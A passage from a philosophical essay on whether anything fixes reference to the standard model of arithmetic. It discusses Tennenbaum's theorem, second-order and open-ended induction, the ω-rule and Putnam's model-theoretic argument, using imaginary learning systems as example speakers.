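### Which things the procedure can add

The procedure must cover everything Tally calls a number, because knowing only that Tally can add any two ordinary numerals does not rule out M. M begins with the ordinary numbers, and its addition is computable on that part.

Horsten derives the condition from how we teach addition. The teacher tells the child how to find the sum of any two natural numbers, so a child who can't apply the method to some pair hasn't completely mastered it. But the sceptic Thoralf, who doubts that accepting PA picks out the standard model, can ask which things "any two natural numbers" covers. If it covers elements that no numeral names, nobody has mastered the method for them. But if we assume that it doesn't cover them, we are assuming what we were trying to explain.

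If we say instead that the numbers are just the things our ordinary numerals name, we have no use for Tennenbaum's theorem, because the numerals 0, S0, SS0 and so on already have the form of the standard model. Carrara, Plebani and Martino make a related point in a chapter of Boccuni and Sereni's *Objectivity, Realism, and Proof* (2016). They argue that to learn a method for adding any two numerals, we must already understand that a numeral in general is a finite string of signs, and that this understanding alone is enough to pick out the standard model.

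If we allow unfamiliar notations, we cannot exclude non-standard elements by requiring that numbers have written names, because every such element has a finite name in the notation of fractions and integers. But Tennenbaum's theorem shows that nobody could add in this notation or any other that names the elements of a non-standard model.

### Whether we already need to understand "finite"

Button and Smith object that Thoralf has no reason to accept the argument, because we can't explain "computable" to him without using the idea he doubts. A computation has to end after finitely many steps, which means after some ordinary number of steps, and Thoralf is asking how we single out the ordinary numbers.

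Button and Smith compare the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem with a simpler one. If every element of a model of PA has only finitely many elements before it, the model is standard. When we learn to count backwards, we learn that every number has only finitely many predecessors, so the numbers we mean must form the standard model. Nobody would expect this to persuade Thoralf, since it explicitly uses "finitely many". Button and Smith think the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem has the same defect, although it is harder to see there.

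Suppose Thoralf takes "finite" to cover every element of M, including c. PA proves that the pencil-and-paper method of adding always ends, so this is true in M as well, though there the number of steps may be non-standard. Everything we say about our ability to add is therefore true on Thoralf's interpretation.

Halbach and Horsten anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that a mathematical definition of "computable" would be useless here, and appealed instead to our practical ability to manipulate signs. Button and Smith reply that our actual abilities extend only to fairly small numbers. We can add any two numbers only "in principle", meaning that we could do it if we were allowed whatever finite amount of time it took. Walter Dean had tried a similar approach in a 2002 talk, using limits on how long a procedure may take. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps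 for an input of size n is at most c · nᵏ for some fixed numbers c and k. But the definition is meant to allow only ordinary numbers as c and k, so Thoralf can raise the same question about it.

Dean (2014) later drew the opposite conclusion in *Models and Computability*, arguing that Tennenbaum's theorem does not help to fix what our number words refer to and suggests instead that some of our vocabulary for computation is relative to a model. In Skolem's paradox, a set is uncountable inside a model but countable from outside. Similarly, addition in M is computable inside M, where a computation may take c steps, but not from outside. If "computable" can vary in this way, its meaning is no more fixed than that of the number words we wanted it to explain.

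In *Ruling out Nonstandard Models of first-order PA* (2006), a post to a mailing list, Horsten called avoiding the charge of circularity the tricky part. He replied to the charge in 2012 that we have to use our own language, with the meanings it already has, because we have no other language to argue in. He also denied that his question about how we fix reference required him to answer a sceptic.

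This reply is reasonable for an observer asking about someone else. If we already understand "finite", we can use it to describe Tally's procedure, and Tally need not understand it. But Button and Smith's comparison still matters to such an observer. We could also use "finite" to say directly that Tally means numbers with finitely many predecessors, and we would then need only some fact about Tally that makes this true. Its adding procedure provides such a fact only if the procedure covers everything Tally calls a number.

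### Changing the basic vocabulary

Tennenbaum's theorem is about addition and multiplication, but we can express the content of PA in other terms. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can define the symbols of each in the language of the other so that, with the definitions added, they prove the same sentences. For example, PA is definitionally equivalent to a theory of finite sets. We count n as a member of m if 2ⁿ appears when we write m as a sum of different powers of two. Since 13 = 2⁰ + 2² + 2³, 13 serves as the set whose members are 0, 2 and 3. This theory of sets has no computable non-standard models either.

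Pakhomov (2022), in *How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem*, constructed a theory equivalent to Peano arithmetic that does have a computable non-standard model. Its only basic symbol is S, which here is a relation between three things, not successor. In this theory, x is a member of y if S(x, y, z) holds for every z. A procedure can decide whether S holds of any three elements of Pakhomov's model. But confirming that x is a member of y this way would require checking infinitely many z. Membership, and with it addition, can therefore be uncomputable even though S is computable.

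A procedure builds the model by adding elements one at a time and guessing which sentences will be true of them. Some guesses are wrong, and the procedure has to correct them later without changing any answers it has already given about S. Pakhomov defined S so that this is always possible. An element introduced because of a wrong guess can take on a different role that fits the same answers. To make the model non-standard, he added a false sentence that PA cannot refute, of the same kind as Ledger's "PA is inconsistent".

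This shows that Halbach and Horsten's conclusion depends on which operation we calculate. It doesn't directly refute them, since they require a procedure for adding, and it doesn't contradict Tennenbaum's theorem. If a network's basic relation were S, and it decided S by a procedure and accepted the equivalent of everything PA proves, its sentences and calculations together would still fit a non-standard model. The best reason why a procedure for adding should matter more than one for deciding S seems to be Quinon and Zdanowski's, that we learn and use numbers by counting and adding, but this is a fact about us that might not be true of a system.

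Pakhomov also proved that the choice of vocabulary makes no such difference to true arithmetic. No theory definitionally equivalent to true arithmetic has a computable model that corresponds to a non-standard one. If the basic relations were computable, we could define every set that an element stores by a formula with at most a fixed number of alternations between "all" and "some". But whatever that number is, a non-standard model of true arithmetic has elements that store sets of ordinary numbers needing more alternations.

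So if Tally accepted all of true arithmetic and could calculate with any basic vocabulary equivalent to the usual one, Pakhomov's escape would not work. However, no machine can accept exactly the true sentences. It is not known whether the escape works for theories in between, such as PA with all the true sentences up to a certain level of complexity. Pakhomov conjectures that equivalent theories with computable non-standard models exist at every such level.

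### When every function is computable

Hermes and Kirst proved versions of Tennenbaum's theorem in constructive type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which a program can compute every function we can define. They added a form of Church's thesis, an axiom stating within the theory that every function is computable. The operations of any model are then computable, so the theorem doesn't need computability as a separate condition. In one version, a model of PA is standard if one function lists all its elements and another decides whether two elements are equal. The proof also assumes Markov's principle, that a search succeeds if it cannot fail forever.

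Hermes and Kirst also give a stronger result, due to David McCarty, about Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but a logic that does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Given Markov's principle and one further assumption about when functions exist, every model of Heyting arithmetic is standard. So whether non-standard models exist can depend on the mathematics we use to look for them. But this would not satisfy Thoralf, because constructive type theory takes the natural numbers as a basic type, and he would ask how we know what that type contains.

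Their discussion also shows what an ability to add must include. Some constructive proofs of the completeness theorem build models out of expressions. In a non-standard model of this kind, we can add two expressions by writing a plus sign between them, which is computable. But no procedure can tell whether two expressions stand for the same element. So adding must include putting the answer in a form we can compare with other answers. Tally does this for ordinary sums, since it returns a numeral, but a system that only returned "c + c" when asked to add c to itself would not.

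### Counting in time

In conversation with Horsten, Øystein Linnebo suggested that counting might do the same work as adding, and more simply. We can in principle count up to any natural number. Each number presumably takes some minimum amount of time to count, and any two moments are only finitely many seconds apart, so we could never reach a non-standard number by counting from 0. If our numbers are the ones we can count up to, they form the standard model, and we need neither Tennenbaum's theorem nor induction. (Horsten sets aside exotic physical theories in which a computer near a black hole might complete infinitely many steps.)

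Horsten agrees that this picks out the right model, but he doubts that it describes how a child's words get their meaning. Counting shows the child that 0, 1, 2 and so on are numbers, but not that nothing else is. The teacher might add, "and that is all the natural numbers there are." But Horsten argues that to understand this fully, the child would need to know that every number comes at the end of some finite series of moments, and a child who is just learning to count doesn't have that concept. To learn to add, the child only has to respond correctly to instructions such as "28, 23: add!"

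The contrast seems weaker than Horsten suggests. The child learns to add "any two natural numbers", and as we have seen, this phrase leaves the same question open as "that is all". Carrara, Plebani and Martino also point out that adding depends on physical facts as much as counting does. On Horsten's account, counting gives the right numbers only if time has the right structure. Similarly, if space shrank whenever we wrote two numerals next to each other, the usual way of adding would give the wrong sums. They conclude that if we acquire the idea of a finite string through practice, practice at counting is already enough.

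Hartry Field proposed a different use of time, which Berry describes and criticises in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*. Suppose that time goes on forever and that any two moments are finitely many seconds apart. The seconds from now on are then ordered like the natural numbers. Suppose also that a speaker believes this, and uses words for moments and for earlier and later with their ordinary meanings. If we interpreted the speaker's number words as covering non-standard elements, the belief would be false, because no seconds match those elements. Field suggests that we can reject the interpretation for this reason.

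Berry objects that Field's proposal covers only people who hold this belief about time, although people with no view about cosmology also seem to mean the ordinary numbers. The proposal also fails if time will end. And a belief about time is not part of what we mean by "number". Since we sometimes have false beliefs, an interpretation that makes this one false may still be correct. Finally, Field's proposal seems to imply that if time had a non-standard structure, our number words would refer to non-standard numbers, even if we had no evidence of the difference.

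### An endless series of coin flips

Berry's own argument relies on what is physically possible instead of the actual structure of time. She imagines someone who wants to interpret a speaker's number words as applying to the elements of a non-standard model, but who must keep the ordinary meanings of the speaker's words for physical things and physical possibility.

The speaker can number coin flips in the order they happen, starting from 0, and will accept this case of induction: if flip 0 lands heads, and flip n + 1 lands heads whenever flip n does, then for every number n there is an nth flip and it lands heads. The speaker thinks this must hold however the coins fall, because no physical process could make induction fail.

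Berry then assumes that an endless series of independent random events is physically possible, such as coin flips or repeated measurements of an electron's spin. The series has a first event, and each event has a next one. She argues that any combination of outcomes is possible because the events are random and independent. For example, heads could come up on exactly those flips that are finitely many places after the first, and tails on all later flips, if there are any.

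In this case flip 0 lands heads, and each flip that lands heads has a next flip that also does. But if the speaker's numbers include c, either there is no flip number c or it lands tails. The speaker's principle would be false, so induction would fail in a physically possible case. Berry concludes that the non-standard interpretation is wrong, because it makes something central to the speaker's idea of number false. Unlike Field's argument, hers doesn't require the speaker to believe that time or anything in the cosmos is actually endless.

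It does depend on physics in another way, since the laws of nature might not allow an endless series of random events. Berry regards her assumption as plausible but not beyond doubt, and suggests that we could appeal instead to a wider sense of possibility than the laws of nature allow. The step from randomness to the possibility of every combination also needs some defence, because any particular infinite series of fair coin flips has probability zero, and we have to assume that such an outcome can still be possible. The possible outcomes play the same role here as "all sets of numbers" in second-order logic, which the next section discusses.

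Thoralf will also notice that we used "finitely many" to describe the flips that land heads. Berry allows this because we use the phrase in our own reasoning about the speaker, who doesn't have to understand it. She is answering an opponent who accepts ordinary mathematics and our references to physical things, but claims that we cannot explain how anyone refers to the natural numbers. She doesn't claim to answer someone who doubts all of these together. She also thinks it would be strange if our idea of number depended on beliefs about physical possibility, and suspects there must be some other kind of answer.

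Berry's argument cannot be applied to Tally as it stands, because Tally's language has no words for coins, time or physical possibility. Tally therefore has no principle about coin flips that a non-standard interpretation could make false.

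## Would a stronger logic or an open-ended rule of induction settle it?

The argument from coin flips used induction on landing heads, a property that the language of arithmetic cannot express. PA has no induction axioms for such properties. In a non-standard model, being an ordinary number is another such property. If induction covered every property, it would cover this one too, and there could be no non-standard elements like c.

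Some logicians therefore move to a stronger language in which we can say "all properties". Others keep the first-order language and commit to accepting induction for any predicate anyone introduces later.

### Dedekind's theorem

Second-order logic adds variables for properties, or equivalently for sets of objects, and lets "all" and "some" apply to them. One sentence can then replace the infinitely many induction axioms of PA:

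∀X [(X0 ∧ ∀x(Xx → XSx)) → ∀x Xx]

In words, if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every number has it. We write PA² for the theory consisting of this sentence and the two axioms about successor. It needs no axioms for addition and multiplication, because we can define both from successor in second-order logic, as Väänänen (2020) notes in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*.

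The idea goes back to Richard Dedekind's 1888 book on the nature of numbers. Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, quote a letter in which Dedekind imagines a number series mixed up with "alien intruders", extra elements that have successors of their own. We would like to exclude them by saying that a genuine number is one we can reach from the first in finitely many steps. Dedekind rejected this as a vicious circle, since it uses numbers to explain what numbers are. He instead defined the genuine numbers as the things that belong to every set that contains the first number and the successor of each of the set's members. This excludes the intruders, because the genuine numbers on their own form such a set.

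Dedekind proved that all models of PA² are isomorphic. Ludușan (2018), in *Determinacy of Reference, Schematic Theories, and Internal Categoricity*, gives a modern version of the proof. Suppose A and B are both models, and write 0 and S for zero and successor in A, and 0′ and S′ for zero and successor in B. We consider sets of pairs (a, b), with a from A and b from B, that meet two conditions:

- the set contains (0, 0′);
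- if the set contains (a, b), it also contains (Sa, S′b).

The set of all pairs meets both conditions. Let F be the set of pairs that belong to every such set. F is then the smallest set that meets both conditions.

Every element of A has a partner in F, by induction. The partner of 0 is 0′, and if a has the partner b, then Sa has the partner S′b. No element of A has two partners. If 0 had another partner z, we could remove (0, z) from F and still have a set that met both conditions, because 0 is not a successor and so the second condition never requires that pair. This contradicts the fact that F is the smallest such set. A similar argument shows that if a has only one partner, so does Sa, and induction extends this to all of A. The same reasoning with A and B exchanged shows that every element of B also has exactly one partner. F therefore matches the two models one to one, and by the second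 condition it preserves successor.

This proof uses induction for properties such as "has a partner in A". Suppose A is the standard model and B has an extra element c. In B, 0′ has a partner in A, and whenever an element has one, so does its successor. But c has no partner, because every element of A is paired with an ordinary number in B. Induction for this property therefore fails in B, so B is not a model of PA².

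Dedekind wanted to show that we can describe the numbers without relying on intuitions of space or time, and Maddy and Väänänen think he succeeded. His success would not settle whether the theorem also explains how someone's words refer to the standard model.

### Which properties are all the properties?

Suppose Tally learns the second-order language and accepts PA². By Dedekind's theorem, Tally means the standard model if its property variables have what logicians call the full reading, ranging over every set of elements in the domain.

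Leon Henkin introduced a weaker reading of second-order logic. On his reading, the set variables may range over only some subsets of the domain, as long as these include every subset that a formula of the second-order language defines. A Henkin model consists of a domain and a collection of its subsets that meets this condition. The full reading is the special case in which the collection includes every subset of the domain.

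PA² again has non-standard models on Henkin's reading. Henkin proved that a sentence follows from the axioms of second-order logic if and only if it is true in every Henkin model. The compactness theorem follows from this, as in the first-order case, and the same argument as before gives a Henkin model of PA² with a non-standard element c. The ordinary numbers still form a set in this model, but that set is not among the values of the property variables, so the induction sentence doesn't apply to it.

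Henkin's theorem also means that no second-order proof Tally writes can reveal which reading it intends, since every such proof is correct on both. In a passage that Button and Walsh quote, Hilary Putnam concluded that using the formalism does not fix its intended interpretation. If Tally also accepts the sentence "my variables range over all sets", we can ask the same question about "all sets". The next section considers that reply in general.

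Other strong logics face a similar problem. Button and Walsh list several that would make arithmetic categorical. One adds a quantifier for "there are finitely many", and another allows infinitely long sentences, such as "everything is 0, or the successor of 0, or the successor of that, and so on". Understanding the quantifier or the "and so on" seems to require the idea we wanted to explain. No logic for which the compactness theorem holds can make arithmetic categorical, because the argument with c would apply to it.

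Stewart Shapiro argues in the opposite direction, starting from the claim that mathematicians clearly talk about one number structure. First-order logic cannot explain how they do this, so he concludes that the best explanation is that they understand something stronger. The argument has some force when applied to mathematicians, if we are more confident that they share a subject than we are of any theory of how they do it. It can't help with Tally, because it would have to assume that Tally means one number structure, which is what we are trying to find out.

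### Induction for words we have not yet learned

Vann McGee, Charles Parsons and Shaughan Lavine proposed a remedy that stays closer to PA. Ludușan explains it by asking what happens when we add a new predicate to the language. The induction axioms of ordinary PA cover only the formulas of the old language, so someone can accept all of them and still reject induction for the new predicate. Someone with an open-ended commitment to induction is prepared to accept it for any predicate in any extension of the language.

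Lavine argues that mathematicians treat induction as an open-ended rule. In group theory, for example, they define the nth power of an element by repeated multiplication, and use induction on n to prove that this always gives exactly one result. The elements need not be numbers, so the language of arithmetic cannot express the property used in the induction. Yet no mathematician asks for a new axiom before taking this step. McGee thinks that mastering the open-ended rule is a basic part of learning arithmetic.

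Suppose Tally has made this commitment, and someone adds the predicate "standard" to its language, meaning "is an ordinary number". Zero is standard, and the successor of a standard number is standard, so Tally must accept that every number is standard. This would be false if Tally's numbers included c.

Button and Walsh object to one formal version of the rule, in which a letter P may stand for any set of elements. Such a letter is only a second-order variable in different notation, so we can ask again whether "any set" has the full reading. Shapiro replies that a speaker need only be able to recognise each set when someone defines it, not grasp all sets at once. This is a more modest requirement, but it rules out c only if someone could define the set of ordinary numbers for the speaker, and the sceptic Thoralf doubts that anyone can.

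### Two systems compare their numbers

Parsons used open-ended induction to show how two speakers could find out that their numbers have the same form. His speakers, Kurt and Michael, each have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". We can replace the speakers with Tally and a third imaginary network, Abacus, which learned arithmetic separately. Both networks accept PA and treat induction as open-ended. We can call Tally's numbers T-numbers and Abacus's numbers A-numbers.

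Each network first adds the other's number words to its own language. They then introduce the phrase "the match of x" by two rules. The match of Tally's zero is Abacus's zero, and the match of the next T-number after x is the next A-number after the match of x. (Lavine allows such additions only if they bring no new objects into the domain, and argues that step-by-step definitions meet this condition.) The networks can now prove three things:

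1. Every T-number has an A-number as its match. This is true of Tally's zero, and if it is true of x, it is true of the next T-number. Tally therefore needs induction for a predicate that contains Abacus's word "A-number".
2. Different T-numbers have different matches. Tally proves this by induction too, using the axioms that zero is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors.
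3. Every A-number is the match of some T-number. This is true of Abacus's zero and passes from each A-number to the next. Here Abacus needs induction for a predicate that contains Tally's word "T-number".

Further inductions show that the matching also preserves sums and products, so every sentence of arithmetic is true of the T-numbers if and only if it is true of the A-numbers.

Now suppose Tally makes the comparison with Ledger, which accepts the false sentence "PA is inconsistent". If both accepted induction for each other's words, they could prove that their numbers match. But they disagree about whether PA is consistent, so they could then derive a contradiction. At least one of them would have to give something up, although the proof doesn't show which. Ledger could keep its axiom by rejecting induction for "is the match of some T-number". It would then be claiming that Tally's numbers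 match only the beginning of its own. Rejecting induction here would be much better evidence than the false axiom that Ledger means a non-standard model, because a system that was simply wrong about the ordinary numbers would have no reason to reject it.

The two networks can correctly conclude that their numbers match even if neither means the standard model. If the T-numbers and the A-numbers both include elements like c and have the same form, every step of the proof still works.

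Button and Walsh report a different doubt from Hartry Field, who asked what entitles Kurt to assume that Michael will accept Kurt's new predicates and use induction for them. In our case, the third step depends on Abacus accepting induction for a predicate it first encountered in the conversation. Even if Abacus accepts it, Tally can't be sure that Abacus has understood "T-number" correctly. Suppose that Abacus's numbers include c and Tally's don't. Abacus might wrongly take "T-number" to cover something that matches c, and accept the induction sincerely. People who share a language and an education usually have good reason to trust each other on such points, but this trust comes from their common background, not from the proof.

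### What accepting a new predicate would show

We could test Tally for the open-ended commitment by teaching it the word "standard". We would tell it that 0 is standard and that the successor of any standard number is standard, then ask whether every number is standard. Suppose Tally says yes, by induction.

We would expect this if Tally means the ordinary numbers, but also if Tally's numbers include c and Tally has taken "standard" to apply to all of them, since what we have taught Tally would then be true. We could add that a standard number is one we can reach from 0 in finitely many steps, but Tally may understand "finitely many" in a way that allows c steps.

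A refusal would be more informative. Someone who had a non-standard model in mind, and understood "standard" as we do, would agree that 0 is standard and that the number after any standard number is standard, but would deny that every number is. So if Tally refused the induction, we would have reason to think that it means a non-standard model or that its commitment to induction is limited. Its acceptance gives us some evidence against both, but that evidence is only as strong as our evidence that it has learned the word correctly.

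Testing more predicates doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Tally accepts induction for a thousand new predicates. The sentences it accepts are still first-order, so the compactness argument still gives a model with non-standard elements in which induction holds for all thousand predicates. Tally's commitment to induction can exclude every such model only if it covers predicates that nobody has taught Tally yet, and a finite record cannot establish that. A learned system might accept induction for the first thousand predicates and reject it for the next, or change its answers after further training.

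Julien Murzi and Brett Topey argue that the commitment is a disposition to infer, which a speaker has before meeting any particular predicate. Speitel (2024) discusses their view in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*. Murzi and Topey think speakers are disposed to accept a rule such as induction however their language grows. They also assume that, for every object, some possible extension of the language has a name for it. From this they argue that second-order variables must have the full reading. One objection is that we can't describe such a disposition without talking about all possible languages, which is as hard to understand as talking about all sets. Speitel thinks this objection is too demanding, since a person can follow a rule whatever happens without surveying everything that could happen. But he asks why Murzi and Topey need second-order logic, since open-ended induction would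 achieve the same result for arithmetic without it.

If Murzi and Topey are right, Tally's answers are evidence of the disposition that matters, just as a few correct sums are evidence of an ability to add. To find out whether Tally has that disposition, we might have to look at how it learns new words as well as which sentences it accepts.

A better test predicate would have a meaning we can check without arithmetic. In *Σ01 Soundness isn't Enough*, Berry uses "there is an nth Roman emperor". She imagines that the empire returns and lasts forever, so that the emperors form a series like the ordinary numbers. A speaker who accepts induction for this predicate holds that if there is a first emperor, and each emperor has a successor, then for every number n there is an nth emperor. If the speaker's numbers include c, this is false, because no emperor is left for c. This argument needs only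 one speaker, unlike Parsons's, but it works only if the world contains an endless series of some kind, which Berry treats as a question for physics. Like her argument from coin flips, it doesn't apply to Tally, which has no words for physical things.

### A proof of uniqueness from within

The proof that Tally and Abacus give is an example of internal categoricity. We usually state Dedekind's theorem from outside, as a claim about all the models of a theory. The internal version is a single sentence of second-order logic. It states that if N with 0 and S, and N′ with 0′ and S′, both satisfy the axioms, then some one-to-one correspondence between N and N′ preserves zero and successor. Väänänen calls a theory internally categorical if the ordinary axioms of second-order logic prove the corresponding sentence for it. PA² has this property because Dedekind's proof uses only those axioms.

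Anything these axioms prove is true in every Henkin model, so the internal theorem doesn't depend on the full reading. Väänänen therefore rejects the common claim that only the full reading can make arithmetic categorical. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) explains that the internal theorem also implies Dedekind's original one, since the full reading is a special case of Henkin's.

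However, this uniqueness holds only within each Henkin model. If the numbers in one model include c, every other structure in its collection of sets that satisfies the axioms also has an element corresponding to c. The set of ordinary numbers alone would be an exception, but it is not in the collection. A second Henkin model may have a number series of a different form, and the theorem doesn't apply across models. So if Tally proves the internal theorem, it has accepted one more sentence that is true whether or not its numbers include c.

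Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity cannot explain how number words get their reference, because the theorem isn't about words. They think its value lies in showing that two speakers are engaged in the same practice. Parsons used it for this purpose. His separate answer to the sceptic was that we can only say what our words refer to by using those words, as when we say that "27" refers to 27.

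Lavine argued that if it makes sense to imagine two rival versions of the numbers, we can put both into one language and prove that they match. Ludușan replies that the theorem relates one set of predicates to another, and that once we ask what the predicates refer to, we have to consider different models again. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026), which examines the view that there is more than one legitimate arithmetic, makes the related point that the proof needs a combined language that already contains both speakers' theories. Someone who thinks that Tally and Ledger are both right, each about different numbers, need not agree that the two could share a language in which induction holds for everything.

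If we already mean the ordinary numbers, we can still use the internal theorem. We could add Tally's number words to our own language and prove that its numbers match ours. We would have to assume that induction on Tally's numbers holds for all our predicates, including "ordinary number". But that assumption already implies that Tally's numbers are the ordinary ones, and Field questions this kind of assumption.

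### Inferring "all" from infinitely many cases

David Hilbert suggested a rule with infinitely many premises, now called the ω-rule. If 0 has a property, and 1 has it, and so on, we may infer that every number has it. Povich (2024), in *The Symbolic Approach to the Omega Rule*, notes that adding this rule to certain theories of arithmetic gives true arithmetic.

Ledger cannot follow this rule. For each numeral, it already denies that the number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, so the rule would let it infer that PA is consistent.

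But the ω-rule does not exclude all non-standard models if we use it only in the language of arithmetic. It then gives us true arithmetic, which has non-standard models, as we saw earlier. To exclude them, the ω-rule, like induction, has to be open-ended, meaning that it also applies to any vocabulary we add. Suppose we add the name c, and accept that c is greater than 0, greater than 1, greater than 2 and so on. The rule lets us infer that c is greater than every number. Since c is itself a number, it would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

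It is also unclear whether a finite being can follow the rule, since nobody can go through infinitely many premises. Jared Warren thinks we can follow it, and *Jared Warren's "Infinite Reasoning"* (2021) discusses his example of adding the rule to PA. He points out that reasoning from infinitely many premises doesn't mean writing out an infinitely long proof. In his view, it requires only the ability to make a single inference from them, which doesn't let anyone compute what no machine can. A person may accept infinitely many claims, such as that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3 and so on, without having thought about most of them. *Inferential Quantification and the ω-Rule* also defends the view that people sometimes use rules of this kind. It argues that anyone who thinks logical words get their meaning from our inferences should accept infinite rules for "all" and "some".

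Even if Warren is right, we would have trouble recognising such an inference in Tally. Suppose Tally accepts many instances of a claim and then accepts the general claim. It may have used the ω-rule, or noticed that the instances all have proofs of the same pattern and generalised from that by a finite rule, or guessed. The record of accepted sentences would be the same in each case.

Thoralf will ask which premises the words "and so on" cover. If they cover one premise for each element of a non-standard model, the rule doesn't exclude that model. Povich suggests, following a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, that this gets the order of explanation wrong. On this view, accepting the rule is part of what gives the dots in "0, 1, 2, …" their meaning, so we don't understand the dots first and then discover that the rule is valid. If so, the rule may still help explain what a speaker means, but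 we would need to know that the speaker follows it.

In *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, Warren and Waxman deny that arithmetical truth would be determinate just because a machine could check infinitely many cases in a finite time.

### Fixing the meaning of "infinitely many"

Speitel's own proposal adds the expression "there are infinitely many" to first-order logic, and adds to PA the axiom that no number has infinitely many numbers before it. It needs neither second-order logic nor, in its final form, a rule with infinitely many premises. In a non-standard model, c has all the ordinary numbers before it, so the new axiom excludes such models if "infinitely many" has its ordinary meaning.

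To explain how it gets that meaning, Speitel starts with two rules of inference. For any predicate P:

- from "there is at least one P", "there are at least two Ps", "there are at least three Ps" and so on, infer "there are infinitely many Ps";
- from "there are infinitely many Ps", infer "there are at least n Ps", for any particular n.

He shows that only one interpretation of "infinitely many" makes both rules valid. Suppose there were two, and the Ps count as infinitely many on one of them. By the second rule, there is at least one P, there are at least two Ps, and so on. These sentences don't contain the new expression, so they are also true on the other interpretation. By the first rule, the Ps then count as infinitely many on that interpretation too. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two interpretations always agree.

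No procedure can list all the truths about infinity. Button and Walsh took this as a reason to think that we could grasp a logic of this strength only through its semantics. Speitel answers that a few rules can settle what an expression means even if they leave many questions about it open, so the argument doesn't require a complete list.

But the first rule has infinitely many premises, so Speitel replaces it. The new rule lets us infer that there are infinitely many Ps if some relation puts them in an order with a first member and no last one. This is how we normally argue that there are infinitely many primes. In order of size, 2 is the first prime, and for every prime there is a larger one. If there were only finitely many Ps, any ordering would have a last member. And if there are infinitely many, some relation orders them in the required way. Speitel proves that the old and new rules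 are equivalent.

To prove this, he has to assume that whether there are infinitely many Ps depends only on which things there are and which of them are Ps, not on how those things are related. This seems reasonable for a word about quantity, but he acknowledges in a note that someone trying to explain reference may not be entitled to assume it.

Ledger's case shows why the assumption matters. Suppose Ledger learns the new expression, but takes "there are infinitely many Ps" to mean that for every number there is a larger P. The second rule is valid on this reading. The replacement for the first rule is also valid for every order that Ledger can express, because PA proves that if all the Ps are below some number, any such order of them that has a first member also has a last one. The new axiom is true as well, because the numbers before any given number are all smaller than it. Ledger can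 therefore accept the axiom and both finite rules, and still hold that PA is inconsistent without ever contradicting itself.

Speitel's assumption excludes this reading, which depends on the order of the numbers. Some other relation puts the elements before c in an order with a first member and no last, even if Ledger has no word for it. If the replacement rule must also hold for that relation, there are infinitely many numbers before c, and the new axiom is false. So the finite rules give "infinitely many" its ordinary meaning only if they hold for relations that the speaker cannot yet express. We have the same difficulty finding out whether Tally's use of the rules extends to such relations.

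Speitel also considers the objection that his replacement rule uses arithmetical ideas such as order to explain a word that is supposed to fix the meaning of arithmetic. He replies that two notions can make each other more precise, so neither has to be fully determinate before we use it. His result still depends on the set theory in which he states it. He thinks we need only suppose that the membership relation in its models is real membership. The same sets are finite in all such models, but an infinite set can have different subsets in different models. This is his main reason for preferring "infinitely many" to second-order logic.

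## Can any further fact pick out the intended interpretation?

Each remedy in the last section works only if some expression, such as "all properties", "any predicate" or "infinitely many", already has its ordinary meaning. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) argued that we should expect this. He extended Skolem's argument about set theory to all of language, taking into account what speakers observe and do as well as the sentences they accept.

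### Putnam's argument

We can set out his reasoning in six steps.

1. Unless the mind has some non-natural power to grasp mathematical objects, understanding a language comes to nothing more than using it.
2. Use puts two kinds of constraint on an interpretation. It must make the sentences that speakers accept come out true (theoretical constraints), and it must agree with what they measure and observe (operational constraints).
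3. People can measure at most countably many physical magnitudes, each to within some rational margin, so observation supplies at most countably many facts.
4. By the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any interpretation that meets all these constraints has a countable part that also meets them.
5. The intended interpretation of set theory contains uncountably many sets, so this countable part is not the intended interpretation.
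6. The whole use of the language therefore fails to single out the intended interpretation.

Knowing more would not help, because Putnam's argument lets the theory include everything we believe, or even every true sentence. He argues that it would not help either to count what we would observe in situations that never arise as part of use, because we could record these results too only to within a rational margin, which again gives countably many facts. He adds that "would" needs an interpretation like any other word.

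The argument keeps the ordinary meanings of "not", "and" and "all" fixed. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Robert Farrell with pointing out that Putnam has no right to treat these words as special. If something about how we use "all" fixes its meaning, we need a reason to think that nothing could fix the meaning of "finitely many" in the same way.

Tally's intended interpretation is already countable, so the argument needs a countable non-standard model of true arithmetic, M, instead of a countable part of that interpretation. Addition in M works as usual on the ordinary numbers, so M agrees with every sum Tally has worked out or ever will.

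Halbach and Horsten would object that Tally's use also includes a procedure for adding, and that no procedure adds the elements of M. Putnam has a reply, which he takes from Wittgenstein: talk about what an ideal machine or God could compute is mathematics in disguise, so it cannot fix how we should interpret mathematics.

Putnam's main example concerns V = L, a possible axiom of set theory which states that we can build every set by a certain step-by-step construction. Kurt Gödel came to believe it was false. Putnam proved that for any countable collection of real numbers, there is a model of set theory that contains them all and in which V = L is true. Since we can encode all possible measurements in such a collection, no observation could refute V = L. He suggests that if our other axioms don't settle the matter either, V = L may have no truth value independent of the theory we adopt.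 But the natural numbers in these models have their standard order, so someone could accept this conclusion about sets and still hold that arithmetic is determinate.

The corresponding conclusion about arithmetic would be harder to accept. If PA were our only theoretical constraint, "PA is consistent" would be true on some permitted interpretations and false on others. We would then have to say that it is indeterminate whether a program searching for a contradiction in PA will ever halt.

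### Stating a constraint and meeting it

Suppose someone proposes a further constraint, for example that a word refers to whatever normally causes people to use it. Putnam replies that putting this into our theory is "just adding more theory". The enlarged theory still has many models, and "causes" stands for different relations in different models. So adding the constraint can't fix what our words refer to unless "causes" already stands for one particular relation. The same reply seems to work against any constraint anyone could state.

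Lewis objects that a constraint can hold without anyone stating it. An interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make our description of it true. Suppose the constraint is that Tally's adding procedure must work on everything Tally calls a number. If Tally only accepts the sentence "my procedure works on every number", we can reinterpret that sentence along with all the others. But if the constraint governs what Tally's words mean, M is not a correct interpretation, whichever sentences Tally accepts.

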